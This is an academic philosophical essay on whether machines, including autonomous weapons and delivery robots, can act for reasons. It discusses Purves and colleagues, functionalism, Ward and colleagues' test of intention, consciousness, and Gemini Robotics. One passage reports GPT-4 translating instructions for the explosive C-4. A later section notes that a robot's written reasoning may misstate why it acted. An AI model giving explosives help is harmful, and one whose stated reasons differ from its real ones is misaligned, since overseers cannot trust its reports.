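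They could claim only that machines can't act for moral reasons, which would be enough for the rest of their argument. But it isn't obvious why a machine that can treat a closed ward as a reason to turn round could never treat someone's suffering as a reason to stop. Perhaps an agent has to care about suffering to act for that reason, and caring requires feeling. This limit is more plausible than a general lack of beliefs or desires, but it applies only to moral motivation and would leave machines able to act for many other reasons.

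### The racist soldier and the sociopathic soldier

Purves and colleagues support the fourth premise by comparing two imaginary soldiers. The first is a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group. When a neighbouring state, whose people mostly belong to that group, invades his country, his country has a just cause for war and he eagerly enlists. He kills many enemy soldiers out of hatred, but never attacks civilians or uses disproportionate force. If we could instead send a second soldier who would do equally well without such motives, it seems that we should. Since the two soldiers would act the same way, Purves and colleagues conclude that a soldier's reasons matter in themselves.

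An obvious objection is that a racist acts for bad reasons, while a machine supposedly acts for none. A 2015 article in Defense One says that some soldiers act out of hate, whereas robots can never have right reasons, "wrong reasons or any reasons at all". The racist is repellent mostly because of his hatred, which the weapon does not feel.

The sociopathic soldier is a closer comparison. A passage quoted in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021) describes him as taking no pleasure in hurting people, but not treating the fact that an act would harm someone as a reason against it. He joins up, perhaps because he loves following orders, and fights within the rules of war. Purves and colleagues think anyone troubled by sending him to war should be equally troubled by sending an autonomous weapon.

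If the sociopath fires because he was ordered to, he acts for a reason, though not a moral one. His case therefore supports the modest claim that a killer should be able to act for moral reasons, but it doesn't show what to think about something that has no reasons at all.

The sociopathic soldier is also a person, and we expect people to be moved by other people's suffering, so his indifference looks like a failure. A cruise missile is equally unmoved, but we don't think of it as callous. If machines can't have attitudes, the weapon seems more like the missile than like the sociopath. Purves and colleagues assume that psychopaths can't appreciate moral reasons, which fits the comparison with machines better, but they note that some philosophers and psychologists think psychopaths recognise moral facts without being moved by them. Some readers may be uneasy about the soldier because they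 imagine him knowing what he is doing to people.

Our reactions to both soldiers may also reflect worries about what they would do next. We are told that they obey the rules, but in real life a racist or a sociopath with a rifle is dangerous, and this is hard to ignore when we imagine them. An army that sent them would be relying on men with no moral reason to stop if their orders changed. That is a good reason to prefer other soldiers, and a similar worry might apply to a weapon. But this worry is about future conduct, and Purves and colleagues need an objection that holds even when the conduct is faultless.

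The remaining problem, according to Purves and colleagues, could be that the sociopath may kill the right people without finding the decision difficult. Bernard Williams made a similar objection to utilitarianism. In his well-known example, a traveller called Jim can save a group of captives only by shooting one of them himself. Williams thought utilitarians were probably right that Jim should shoot, but objected that they treat this answer as obvious. One could think that a decision to kill should be difficult for whoever makes it, even when it is correct. Purves and colleagues accept that a machine or a sociopath has the advantage of not suffering psychological harm from hard moral choices.

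Armies already contain some sociopaths, since recruiters can't identify them all. Purves and colleagues answer that foreseeing this is different from adopting a policy of sending large numbers of them to fight, and that using autonomous weapons would be a policy. Dombrovszki finds the resemblance between the weapon and the sociopath unsurprising and calls it a feature rather than a bug, because militaries want machines that follow orders precisely and have no moral sense. But an army that recruited sociopaths for their obedience would also be getting what it wanted, and Purves and colleagues object to exactly that kind of recruitment.

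Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, argues that if autonomous weapons can't act for reasons, they are morally preferable to regular troops because they can't act for the wrong reasons either. Regular troops are likely to act for the right reasons, but some will kill out of hatred or revenge. Only ideal soldiers, who always act for the right reasons, would be better than the weapons in this respect, and Young adds that even the preference for them is vulnerable to the argument that the weapons would save lives.

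Young's comparison depends on how much wrong reasons matter compared with right ones. Suppose that in a hundred lawful killings, ninety soldiers act for the right reasons and ten act out of hatred. Replacing them all with machines removes the ten hateful killings, but also the ninety in which someone recognised what was at stake. The machines are better if it is very important that no one kills out of hatred, but the soldiers may be better if it is important that each person who dies is killed by someone who took their life seriously. The intuition about the racist doesn't settle this, because it compares wrong reasons with right ones and leaves out acting for no reasons.

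### Moral worth and right intention

Purves and colleagues say that they could also put their objection in terms of moral worth. On Julia Markovits's account in "Acting for the Right Reasons" (2010), an action has moral worth when the agent performs it for the reasons that make it right. Pulling a child from a river because the child is drowning has moral worth, but doing it only for the reward does not, even though it is still the right thing to do. On this version of the objection, an autonomous weapon could never do anything morally worthy, however well it chose its targets.

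A robot's inability to do anything morally worthy isn't by itself an objection to using it. A hospital ventilator can't do anything morally worthy either, and nobody thinks this is a reason not to use one. Moral worth concerns how much credit someone deserves, and we often don't mind relying on things that deserve none. Purves and colleagues therefore need to show that relying on such things to kill is different.

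For this they turn to just war theory, the tradition of thought about when states may fight and how. One of its traditional requirements is right intention, which they trace to Augustine. It requires a state with a just cause for war to fight for the sake of that cause and not use it as a pretext. Purves and colleagues extend the requirement to individual soldiers and their conduct during war, citing Thomas Nagel and Peter Asaro in support.

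Dombrovszki rejects the extension. Soldiers act under a chain of command, and he thinks it may be enough for commanders to give orders with the right intention. Purves and colleagues anticipate a version of this reply in which soldiers act for the state and their personal motives don't matter. They point out that we care about a police officer's intentions even when she is on duty. If an officer arrests a guilty man because she despises his religion, the arrest may be lawful, but something has still gone wrong. They also imagine a state that deploys racist soldiers as official policy, so that no one could dismiss the racism as a private matter.

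These examples make it plausible that bad motives are a moral flaw in official acts, but they don't show that the absence of motives is also a flaw. If a machine fines a driver who really was speeding, nobody complains that it lacked a proper concern for road safety. Killing is far more serious than a fine, and perhaps that makes reasons necessary. But just war theory as it stands doesn't establish this. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) defends the permissibility of killer robots while accepting that theory's general approach to rights.

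Purves and colleagues say they are defending the view that acting rightly requires the right intention. This view is stronger than anything that follows from Markovits's account, on which the rescuer who wants a reward still does the right thing. The view also leaves open whose intention matters. A commander can send a weapon into battle for excellent reasons, such as protecting a town, even if the weapon has no reasons of its own. Young considers whether the weapon's behaviour might directly express its commanders' reasons, and denies that this gives us grounds to prefer human troops.

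Two members of the original trio later offered a different explanation of what the machine lacks. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins argue that artificial agents can't understand the value of human life, so using them breaches a "martial contract" between opposing combatants. This argument is about what each side owes the people it kills, rather than the credit the killer deserves. It also avoids the awkward claim that machines have no beliefs or desires, but it still needs an account of what it takes to understand the value of a life and why a machine could never do so.

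### Landmines and cruise missiles

Cruise missiles and landmines don't act for the right reasons. If that is the objection to autonomous weapons, it seems that it should apply to these too. Purves and colleagues reply that only the autonomous weapon *chooses* whom to kill. A missile goes where someone sends it, and a mine explodes when anything heavy enough steps on it.

Purves and colleagues accept a surprising consequence of their view. Suppose engineers fit a landmine with sensors so that it detonates under soldiers but not under children. The mine now faces a serious objection that didn't apply before, because it chooses its victims without the right reasons. Purves and colleagues think the improvement in sparing civilians could outweigh this objection, and that the new mine would be morally better in that respect.

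Whether the reply works depends on what "chooses" means. In *Much Ado About Killer Robots*, Leveringhaus suggests that killer robots may differ from mines because they gather information, analyse it, decide how to proceed and then carry out the decision. The improved mine chooses in this sense, but it isn't clear why processing information should bring a duty to have the right reasons. If "chooses" instead means what it does for a soldier, choosing involves seeing something in favour of one option over another. The second premise then implies that machines never choose, and the fifth premise is false.

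Michael Robillard makes a similar point in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*. He objects that critics of autonomous weapons imagine an incoherent machine, one that makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them. In the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons Is Getting Wrong* (2017), he concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us". If he is right, an autonomous weapon's lack of reasons is no more troubling than a rifle's, and we should ask whether the people who built and sent the weapon had good reasons.

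Robillard goes too far if he means that nothing can make decisions without being responsible for them, since young children and dogs seem to do so. But children and dogs have desires, and Purves and colleagues deny that machines do. Their argument requires something stranger, a machine that decides in a sense that calls for reasons but lacks every attitude that reasons involve.

They might do better to argue that the machine replaces a decision rather than makes one. Before autonomous weapons, some person had to judge that this particular soldier was a legitimate target, and could have done so for the right reasons. Now nobody makes that judgement. This avoids Robillard's objection, since it makes no claim about what goes on in the machine. It also explains why the cruise missile is different, because a person selected its target.

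It doesn't exempt the ordinary landmine, however. Neither the mine nor whoever buried it makes a judgement about the particular person who steps on it months later. On this version, the objection applies to the ordinary mine as well as the improved one, which seems more sensible than saying that sensors introduce a moral flaw. Sparrow thinks in *Robots and respect* that the strongest objection to autonomous weapons depends on a related question, whether the robot itself kills or is only the means by which people kill.

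### Why driverless cars are supposed to escape

A driverless car may also have to make life-and-death choices, for example if its brakes fail and it can swerve towards either of two people. It would be no more capable of acting for the right reasons than an autonomous weapon. Purves and colleagues give two grounds for treating the car differently. People build cars for peaceful purposes, and a car will make lethal decisions only rarely, whereas a weapon makes them in normal use.

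Dombrovszki finds neither convincing. He argues that a comparison of how many people cars and weapons kill should include only accidental killings of non-combatants, because combatants are legitimate targets. Counted this way, cars and weapons may not differ by much. But he can't dismiss the killings of combatants so quickly, because the example of the racist soldier, who kills only legitimate targets, is meant to show that reasons matter even then. If the example succeeds, each lawful killing by a weapon counts.

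A better reply is that making such decisions less often reduces the moral problem without removing it. If one unreasoned decision about life and death is a moral problem, a car that makes only one in its lifetime still raises that problem to a small degree. As for purpose, Dombrovszki points out that a state fighting a just war could use autonomous weapons to protect civilians and end the war sooner. Someone could answer that the weapon does this by killing on purpose, while a car causes deaths as a side effect of getting people to work. That difference is real, but it would remain if both machines had reasons.

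Purves and colleagues aren't very worried that their objection may extend beyond weapons. They write that we ought to meet "a high bar" before deploying any artificial intelligence that could make morally serious decisions, and that perhaps no autonomous system could meet it. This weakens their claim to have found an objection to weapons in particular, and it means the argument could also apply to the delivery robot. Nobody built the robot to harm anyone, and it almost never has to choose between two patients' needs, but someone could die because of what it does when it stops in the corridor with the blood.

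Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, consider this wider range of machines, including ones that decide who receives benefits and who bears burdens. They find it plausible that robots will lack many of the mental capacities that human moral decisions require, such as empathy. This problem would arise even without a robot, for example if a hospital let software decide which ward gets the last unit of blood.

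### An objection that other reasons can outweigh

Purves and colleagues claim that there is a strong *pro tanto* reason against using autonomous weapons to make decisions about life and death, meaning a reason that other reasons can outweigh. A promise to meet a friend gives you this kind of reason to turn up, even if you ought to miss the meeting to take someone to hospital. So they accept that it could be right to use autonomous weapons if these were morally much better than human soldiers, for example because they made far fewer mistakes.

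This is why they can still say that their objection doesn't depend on the state of the technology: even a weapon with perfect sensors would lack the right reasons. But whether the objection settles what an army should do does depend on technology, because the army has to weigh it against how much better the weapon performs than a soldier. In Danaher's example, the soldier picks the wrong target in one case out of five and the machine in one out of twenty. Purves and colleagues don't say how large a difference would be enough to outweigh their objection.

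Their opponents can therefore accept the whole argument and still favour the weapons. The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) argues that states are *obligated* to deploy autonomous weapons once these follow the laws of war as well as remotely piloted drones do on average, because the weapons would spare a state's own troops unnecessary danger, including psychological and moral harm. A critic who rejects this has to hold that the absence of right reasons matters more than those troops' lives and health, and an intuition about a sociopath is weak support for that claim.

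Purves and colleagues also consider what would follow if they were wrong and a machine could be an excellent moral agent. We might then be required to hand over all our moral decisions to it, not only those made in war. They mention that some people think autonomy is so valuable that even tremendous benefits couldn't outweigh its loss. On that view, we would have an objection to letting the machine decide even if it acted for all the right reasons.

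## The argument that the right functional organisation is enough

Purves and colleagues deny that machines have beliefs or desires, on the grounds that a machine only does what its program makes it do. Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, would answer that running the right kind of program may be all there is to having beliefs and desires. For example, a hospital porter might come to believe that a ward is closed by seeing a barrier or hearing the news from a colleague. Together with her wish to reach the operating theatre, this belief makes her take the long way round, and she loses it when someone tells her that the ward has reopened. For a functionalist, any state that plays this role is a belief that the ward is closed. As *Against Coercion* (2026) explains, it makes no difference whether the state is in a human brain, a Martian brain or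 an artificial intelligence.

### Roles and interpretations

The delivery robot's map does much of the same job, but *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that functionalism can't settle which machines have beliefs until someone specifies the role a belief must play. If we take the role from everyday generalisations, such as that people do what they think will get them what they want, machines can fill it fairly easily. According to *AI Wellbeing*, this version more or less directly implies that "language agents", which store what they represent as ordinary sentences, can have beliefs and desires. If we take the role from a scientific theory of human cognition, it remains open whether machines can fill it, since it might include details that the robot's map lacks.

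Whether a machine has a state with the right role is also partly an empirical question. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) counts a state as a belief if it represents how things are, and as a desire if it represents a goal or ranks possible outcomes. The paper mentions the objection that an AI system's output may not reflect any stable internal state that functions as a belief. If a robot announces that a ward is closed and then plans a route through it, the announcement is poor evidence of what the robot believes.

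The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered an alternative that depends less on a system's internal workings. He called something an intentional system if we can explain or predict its behaviour by ascribing mental states to it, and he called this approach the "intentional stance". *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) similarly describes AI systems as agents to the extent that they adapt their actions *as if* they had beliefs and goals.

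Functionalism and Dennett's view can lead to different conclusions about the same behaviour. Suppose two delivery robots always do the same thing. One consults a map and compares routes. The other has an impossibly large table that lists which way to turn its wheels for every sequence of camera images it could receive. A functionalist can say that only the robot with the map has beliefs, because nothing in the other one plays the role of a belief. If ascribing beliefs predicts both robots' behaviour equally well, Dennett's view offers no obvious way to distinguish them.

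The interpretive view makes it easy, perhaps too easy, for the robot to have reasons. We can say that a thermostat "wants" the room warm, though this adds almost nothing to knowing that it switches at 18 degrees. Dennett's defenders can reply that the stance is worth taking only when it lets us predict a lot that we couldn't easily predict otherwise, and that whether it does depends on the system, not on our whims. Still, anyone asking whether the patient's fall was the *robot's* reason for stopping will probably want to know more than that it is useful to say so. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, contrasts such instrumentalist approaches with ones that require real internal representations, and argues that the second kind should also require some unity of purpose.

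### A robot that picks up fallen cylinders

Christian List and Philip Pettit wrote *Group Agency* (2011) to argue that organisations can be agents, but they start with what any agent needs. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) reports their three conditions, which they take to be necessary and jointly sufficient:

1. The agent has representational states, such as beliefs, about how things are.
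2. It has motivational states, such as desires or preferences, about how things should be.
3. It can process these states and act on their basis.

Their example is a small robot on a table with some cylinders. When the robot detects a cylinder lying on its side, it goes over and sets it upright. It represents which cylinders have fallen, it has the goal of keeping them upright, and it moves in ways that serve this goal given what it represents. So it is an agent, though a very simple one.

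The delivery robot of the last two sections meets the conditions more comfortably. Its map represents the hospital, its goals include delivering the blood and not leaving an injured person unattended, and its planner uses both the map and the goals to choose what to do. The third condition becomes doubtful, though, if we change the design slightly so that the camera triggers the brakes directly and the planner registers only that the wheels have stopped. The braking circuit and the planner would each do something useful, but no single decision would take account of both the injured person and the blood. Shea's demand for unity of purpose matters in cases like this.

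How the robot acquired its dispositions also matters. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin argues that reinforcement learning produces agents and supervised learning doesn't. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things out and gets rewards, so it learns to exploit how its outputs affect what happens to it next. In supervised learning, it learns to match the answers in a set of examples. The network that the hospital trained on a nurse's marked recordings learned by supervised learning, so it learned which scenes go with "stop" but not what stopping achieves. If Butlin is right, that network isn't an agent, even if a robot that learned from rewards in the same corridors would be.

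A robot that meets all three conditions might act for reasons, or it might only pursue goals. On Davidson's account, even the cylinder robot seems to act for reasons, provided its states count as a belief and a pro attitude. It moves because a cylinder has fallen and it "wants" cylinders upright. But many people will feel that this standard is too easy to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* says there seem to be genuine agents that aren't capable of intentional action, and the cylinder robot could well be one.

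The cylinder robot has no way of assessing what moves it. Pettit himself distinguishes simple agents from agents that reason, which can ask whether one thing they believe supports another. The delivery robot is somewhere in between. Its planner compares helping the fallen patient with delivering the blood, and it would choose differently if the patient were already getting help. But the weights it uses came from its engineers or its training, and it can't ask whether they are right. List and Pettit's conditions are therefore a good test of minimal agency and, on Davidson's account, perhaps of acting for reasons. But meeting them doesn't show that a robot takes anything to count in favour of what it does.

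### Reasons of the computer's own

In *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, Powers (2013) argues that computers could one day act on reasons of their own. He builds on Davidson's view that an agent's reasons consist of intentional states, which are states that are about something, and that these states cause its actions. He explicitly rejects the intentional stance as a basis for his claim because he thinks the computer's own states, not our interpretation of it, will explain its behaviour.

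In Powers's example, a computer kills a man called Jones. It has one state that represents where Jones is standing, one that represents that Jones is to be killed, and one that commands lethal force against him. Powers thinks we would be tempted to call the computer a moral agent if these states cause the killing through the normal operation of the software, but not if an electrical surge flips the relevant switches. Requiring normal operation also gives a sensible result for the delivery robot whose motors cut out when its planner draws too much current. But what counts as "normal" still seems to depend on what the designers intended.

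Powers anticipates the objection that nobody will ever find a reason among a computer's circuits, and replies that nobody will find one among a person's neurons either. A brain scan might show a neuroscientist why a man behaved oddly, but it wouldn't show his reasons, which we describe in terms of beliefs, desires and plans.

A harder objection is that the computer's symbols mean something only to us. In John Searle's thought experiment, a man in a room follows instructions for manipulating Chinese characters and produces sensible answers without understanding a word. Searle thought computers are in the same position. Powers accepts that some things are about the world only because people made them that way, such as maps, sentences on a screen and even shovel handles, which are shaped for a human hand. He calls this external intentionality, but thinks computers could have internal intentionality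 as well. He says he can think of no evidence anyone could have that a computer's internal states are *not* meaningful to it.

Powers's reply puts the burden of proof in a strange place, since we have no such evidence about thermostats either. He adds that we can't directly inspect other people's reasons, which is true, but other people are built like us, and we didn't write their symbols for our own convenience. His reply shows at most that Searle hasn't ruled out internal meaning, and gives us little reason to think any particular computer has it.

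His materialism gives him a better argument. If whatever made humans into moral agents is entirely physical, he says, then no ability is in principle beyond a computer. However, a materialist can still think that computers are the wrong kind of physical thing. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes enactivist accounts, which base agency on the organisation of living things. On the most common version, an agent marks itself off from its surroundings, actively regulates its dealings with them, and has norms that come from what it needs to go on existing. Fourie reports that two philosophers who applied these conditions concluded that current large language models aren't agents. The delivery robot can return to its dock when its battery is low, but the hospital decides what counts as success. A functionalist would answer that the origin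 of a goal doesn't matter, since evolution and upbringing gave the porter many of her goals.

Powers also denies that intentional states require consciousness. His proof is that a book can have contents without being conscious. By his own distinction, though, a book has only external intentionality, because its sentences mean something to its readers. He needs to show that *internal* intentional states can exist without consciousness, and the book example doesn't show that.

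Even if computers do have reasons, Powers's step from there to moral agency is too quick. He defines a moral agent as one that acts from its own reasons to harm or benefit a moral patient, meaning a being whom it matters morally to harm. On this definition, a dog that bites a postman to get him off the lawn might be a moral agent. But Powers says it would be very strange to call small children moral agents, even though he supposes they have intentional states, because they lack the rational capability for full agency. So moral agency must require some further rational capability, which his definition doesn't mention.

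### Intending an outcome

Powers cites Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, who thought a chess computer's moves show quite clearly that it intends to beat its opponent. Purves and colleagues consider the same kind of machine only a program. A criterion for what a machine intends would make the dispute easier to settle. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose one in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. They define the intention *with which* an agent acts, as when someone waters plants with the intention of making them grow, and relate it to the agent's reasons for its decision.

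On their account, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for it were that outcome guaranteed anyway. If Alice's plants were certain to grow whatever she did, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends to make them grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He wouldn't start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. The car's destruction is therefore a side effect that he doesn't intend.

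The formal version uses a causal model of what the agent believes about the world and what it values. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives the agent's decision in each situation it can observe, and a *setting* fixes everything in the model that is left to chance. An agent that follows π intentionally causes the outcomes O in a setting e if three conditions hold:

1. O is part or all of a set of outcomes Y, and e is among the settings W in which we hold those outcomes fixed.
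2. There is another policy π̂ that the agent could have followed, such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\Big[\sum U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\Big]$$

3. No smaller set of outcomes or settings makes this inequality true.

The left side is the total utility the agent expects from what it actually does. The right side is the total utility it would expect from the other policy if, in the settings W, the outcomes in Y still turned out as they would under π.

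Suppose the delivery robot assigns a utility of 10 to getting help to the patient and 4 to getting the blood to theatre on time. It can either stop and call for help or drive on.

| Policy | Outcome held fixed | Value of help | Value of punctual blood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | None | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Drive on | None | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Drive on | Patient gets help | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Drive on | Blood is late | 0 | 0 | 0 |
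| Drive on | Both | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If nothing is fixed, stopping is worth 10 and driving on is worth 4. Once help is guaranteed, driving on is worth 14, so the inequality holds and the robot intends to get help to the patient. If we fix only the late delivery, driving on is worth 0, so the robot doesn't intend the delay. If we fix both outcomes, driving on is worth 10, the same as stopping, so the inequality holds again. Without the third condition, we would have to say that the robot intends the delay too. The condition excludes the delay because guaranteeing help is enough by itself to satisfy the inequality.

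The definition refers to sets of outcomes because an agent can have several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. Alice might give to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction, but she might keep her money if she could have only one of these. The definition refers to settings because the same outcome can be intended on one occasion and happen by luck on another. Ward and colleagues imagine a system that recommends videos and gets a utility of 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. If it shows addictive videos to keep the user watching, it intends her to watch. If she falls asleep with the app on, it still gets a utility of 1, but it didn't intend that outcome, because she would have "watched" whatever it showed her.

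Since we can rarely inspect an AI system's beliefs, Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. We fix the outcome in the world and see whether the system changes its policy. They prove that the two definitions agree if the system always chooses the best policy, however the situation changes, and departs from an alternative policy only when doing so yields strictly more utility.

Ward and colleagues first apply the behavioural test to other researchers' experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so it hadn't intended to get the coin. Another agent, which had trained with coins in many places, changed course, so by this test it intended to get the coin. They admit that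 checking every smaller set of outcomes, as the definition requires, is infeasible.

Ward and colleagues then try the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When a user thinks he is having a heart attack and asks about aspirin, GPT-4 responds that he should call for emergency help and not treat himself. If he adds that an ambulance is on its way, it recommends aspirin. They take this as evidence that it intended him to get medical help. When instructed to make a user say "banana", GPT-4 gives hints until the user says it, and continues if the user says "apple" instead.

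Another of their examples shows that the test can easily mislead. GPT-4 translates French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refuses when the user adds that he already knows how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that naming the explosive may have made GPT-4 recognise what it was translating, or may have changed how it balanced being helpful against being harmless. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* also warns that language models may adapt for seemingly arbitrary reasons, such as irrelevant features of a prompt. We can't tell from these few illustrative conversations how often the test would go wrong.

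### What the definition leaves out

Ward and colleagues' definition captures something important about acting for a reason. We can use it to work out how to test whether Kant's shopkeeper is honest only for the sake of his reputation. We would guarantee his reputation whatever he charges, then see whether overcharging the child now looks as good to him as charging a fair price. Designers can run experiments like this on a machine much more easily than customers can on a shopkeeper.

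But their definition identifies an agent's goals, and goals aren't motivating reasons. Some reasons aren't outcomes. If Alice returns a book because she promised to, her reason is a promise she has already made, and it is hard to see what outcome we should guarantee to test for it. We could call "keeping the promise" the outcome, but this makes her reason look like another thing she wants to bring about.

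The definition also starts from a decision, so it doesn't tell us when a movement counts as one. In an old philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, gets so nervous that he loses control of the car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Ward and colleagues say that Louis didn't intend this because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. Suppose instead that he recognises his uncle just as his hands slip. Louis still doesn't kill him intentionally, but ignorance can no longer explain why. We have to say that the slip wasn't a decision, which raises the same difficulty as Davidson's climber.

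The definition's most important omission is Scanlon's condition. A utility of 10 makes the robot choose to stop, but the definition doesn't require the robot to take the patient's fall to *count in favour* of stopping. Ward and colleagues note that the behavioural version could ascribe intent to a very broad range of systems. Strictly, the definition asks for a change of policy, which excludes a thermostat that leaves the heating off when a fire has warmed the room, because its rule stays the same. The thermostat would seem to pass if we looked only for a change in output. But a system that does change its policy might still make no judgement about what is worth doing.

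This may explain why GPT-4 can pass a test for intention while Fourie, who puts intention at the core of moral agency, thinks it unlikely that any AI system is an individual moral agent. Fourie takes his account of intention from Anscombe and Davidson, so it involves giving reasons and forming beliefs and desires. He also thinks the threshold for moral agency is particularly high, but he doesn't say which part of it AI systems fail to reach, so his view does little to settle whether they act for reasons.

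### Consciousness

Many critics think robots cannot be moral agents because they lack consciousness. Semler calls this the consciousness requirement. It holds that only a being with phenomenal consciousness, for whom there is something it is like to be in its mental states, can be a moral agent. She distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from having information available for memory and reasoning, which she agrees moral agents need. To test the requirement, she imagines philosophers helping to build a robot with every capacity that moral agency involves except consciousness. She argues that such a robot could have four capacities on which the requirement might depend.

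Semler begins with action, which on the standard view requires beliefs, desires and intentions. There is nothing it is like to believe that Switzerland is a country, even while packing a passport for Zurich. Someone can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling any longing for it. Semler considers the objection that only conscious intentional actions make someone a genuine source of what she does, and replies that much of what conscious people do would then not count. I think a different objection is harder to answer. Her examples show that a conscious person can have unfelt beliefs, but it doesn't follow that something which never feels anything could have beliefs. Functionalism would justify that inference, but her critics needn't accept functionalism.

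Moral agents also need moral concepts, such as wrongness and pain. Semler thinks having a concept roughly means being able to use it accurately and in sophisticated ways. Someone who has never felt pain could still know how it changes behaviour, that people want to avoid it and that causing it is bad. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno objects that we grasp wrongness partly through moral emotions. He compares an unfeeling agent to a blind person who can identify colours with a device but can't grasp why some colours strike people as calming. Semler answers that the blind person still has the concept of red, and can learn that blue makes people calm. This seems right, but blind people learn colour words from people who can see. The comparison therefore suggests that a robot could learn moral concepts from beings who feel, but it is less clear that a robot could have those concepts without such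 beings.

On Semler's account, an agent that responds to moral reasons must notice morally relevant features, recognise them *as* reasons, and change its decisions when the reasons change. If the shortest way home would injure a bystander, the agent has to notice the bystander, count the injury as a reason against that route, and be able to go another way. Carissa Véliz objects that an agent must "feel the pull" of moral reasons. Semler replies that people often follow their reasoning without feeling its force, or against what they feel, and that we wouldn't call someone unresponsive to reasons just because feelings played no part in her decisions.

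Véliz can say that this person still cares about something, and that caring takes feeling. Semler answers that an unfeeling agent could desire that others be well off. She also thinks that an agent recognises a reason as a reason if the information features as a reason when it evaluates its options. This only restates the question for anyone who already doubts that a weight in the delivery robot's planner is a judgement. She argues that if a robot can treat the patient's fall as a reason, being unconscious doesn't stop it from acting for that reason, but her argument doesn't show that the robot can treat the fall as a reason.

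Semler is most cautious about moral understanding. She uses Alison Hills's list of abilities, which includes following an explanation of why something is wrong, giving one in one's own words, and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case. None of these obviously involves feeling. Elisa Aaltola objects that moral agency requires sharing other people's feelings, and cites as evidence the failings of psychopaths, who can represent what others feel but don't share it. Semler suggests that psychopaths may just be bad moral agents, or that their failings may come from other deficits in governing themselves.

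Véliz's more modest objection is harder to dismiss. She argues that we need to have felt some pain, though not every kind, to understand why hurting people is wrong. Semler replies that people can't learn what depression is like from ordinary sadness, and that we understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer although we can't imagine its suffering. But everyone in these examples has suffered in some way, and that may be how they know what suffering is. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim is partly speculative. She falls back on arguing that defenders of the requirement must explain why a little experience of pain should make such a difference.

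Even if Véliz is right, her objection is about moral understanding, which requires more than the ability to act for a reason. A delivery robot that had never felt anything might stop *because* someone had fallen, and still not understand what is bad about lying hurt on a corridor floor. Whether we could hold such a robot responsible also depends on what responsibility is. Semler accepts that her argument won't persuade people who think responsibility is tied to emotions. For them, a robot that harmed a patient might be the wrong kind of thing to blame because it couldn't feel guilty, even if it explained exactly why the harm was wrong and offered to make up for it.

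## Machines that state their reasons

Critics of robot moral agency have mostly considered machines that couldn't say why they acted. To find out why such a machine stopped, someone had to study its software or behavior. Language models now control some robots, and some of these robots write out their reasoning before they move. If the delivery robot wrote that a patient had fallen and needed help, and then stopped, it would seem to have told us its reason, but it may have stopped for a different one. Kant's shopkeeper could likewise say that he charges the child a fair price because it is fair, while doing it for his reputation.

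### A robot that writes before it moves

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), by Google DeepMind's robotics team, describes one such system, which combines two models. The orchestrator plans the steps needed to carry out the user's request and checks when each one is complete. The action model turns the orchestrator's instructions and the camera images into movements.

Suppose a user asks the robot to pack a suitcase for a trip to London. With the user's permission, the orchestrator looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast to decide which clothes are suitable. It then sends the action model an instruction, such as to pack the rain jacket. The action model divides this into segments of a few seconds, such as taking the jacket from the wardrobe, and can divide those into simple motions, such as moving the gripper to the left. Before the robot moves, the action model writes these steps in ordinary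 English and adds them to its context window, the material it uses to produce its next output.

In one run, a humanoid robot packed a tennis ball and a water bottle into a bag. After it grasped the ball, its text changed from picking up the ball to putting it in the bag. When the bottle slipped out of its right hand and landed near its left, its next line was about picking up the bottle with the left hand.

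The team reports that having the robot write out its reasoning before it acts brings sizeable gains on tasks with several steps, such as sorting clothes by colour. On longer tasks that also needed planning or a web search, the action model alone made up to 44% progress, even with its written reasoning switched on, while the two models together often made nearly 80%. The team also says people can use the text to predict what the robot will do next, but the evidence is qualitative. Written reasoning can also improve performance without accurately explaining why the robot moved.

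Most of this text is about *what* the robot will do. It has some of the structure that Anscombe found in answers to "Why?", since the robot moves its gripper to pick up the jacket and picks up the jacket to pack it. But the likelihood of rain in London, which is a reason to pack the jacket, appears only in the orchestrator's work. The action model may receive just the instruction, like a porter whose supervisor tells him to take a box upstairs but not why. If the robot has a reason for packing the jacket, perhaps only the system as a whole has it.

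The 2026 successors keep this division of labour. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a reasoning model that plans tasks lasting several minutes and an action model that can control an entire humanoid. According to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), the new reasoning model can plan the next step while the robot carries out the current one. It also halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and lets it resume only when the area is clear, which is close to what the delivery robot does.

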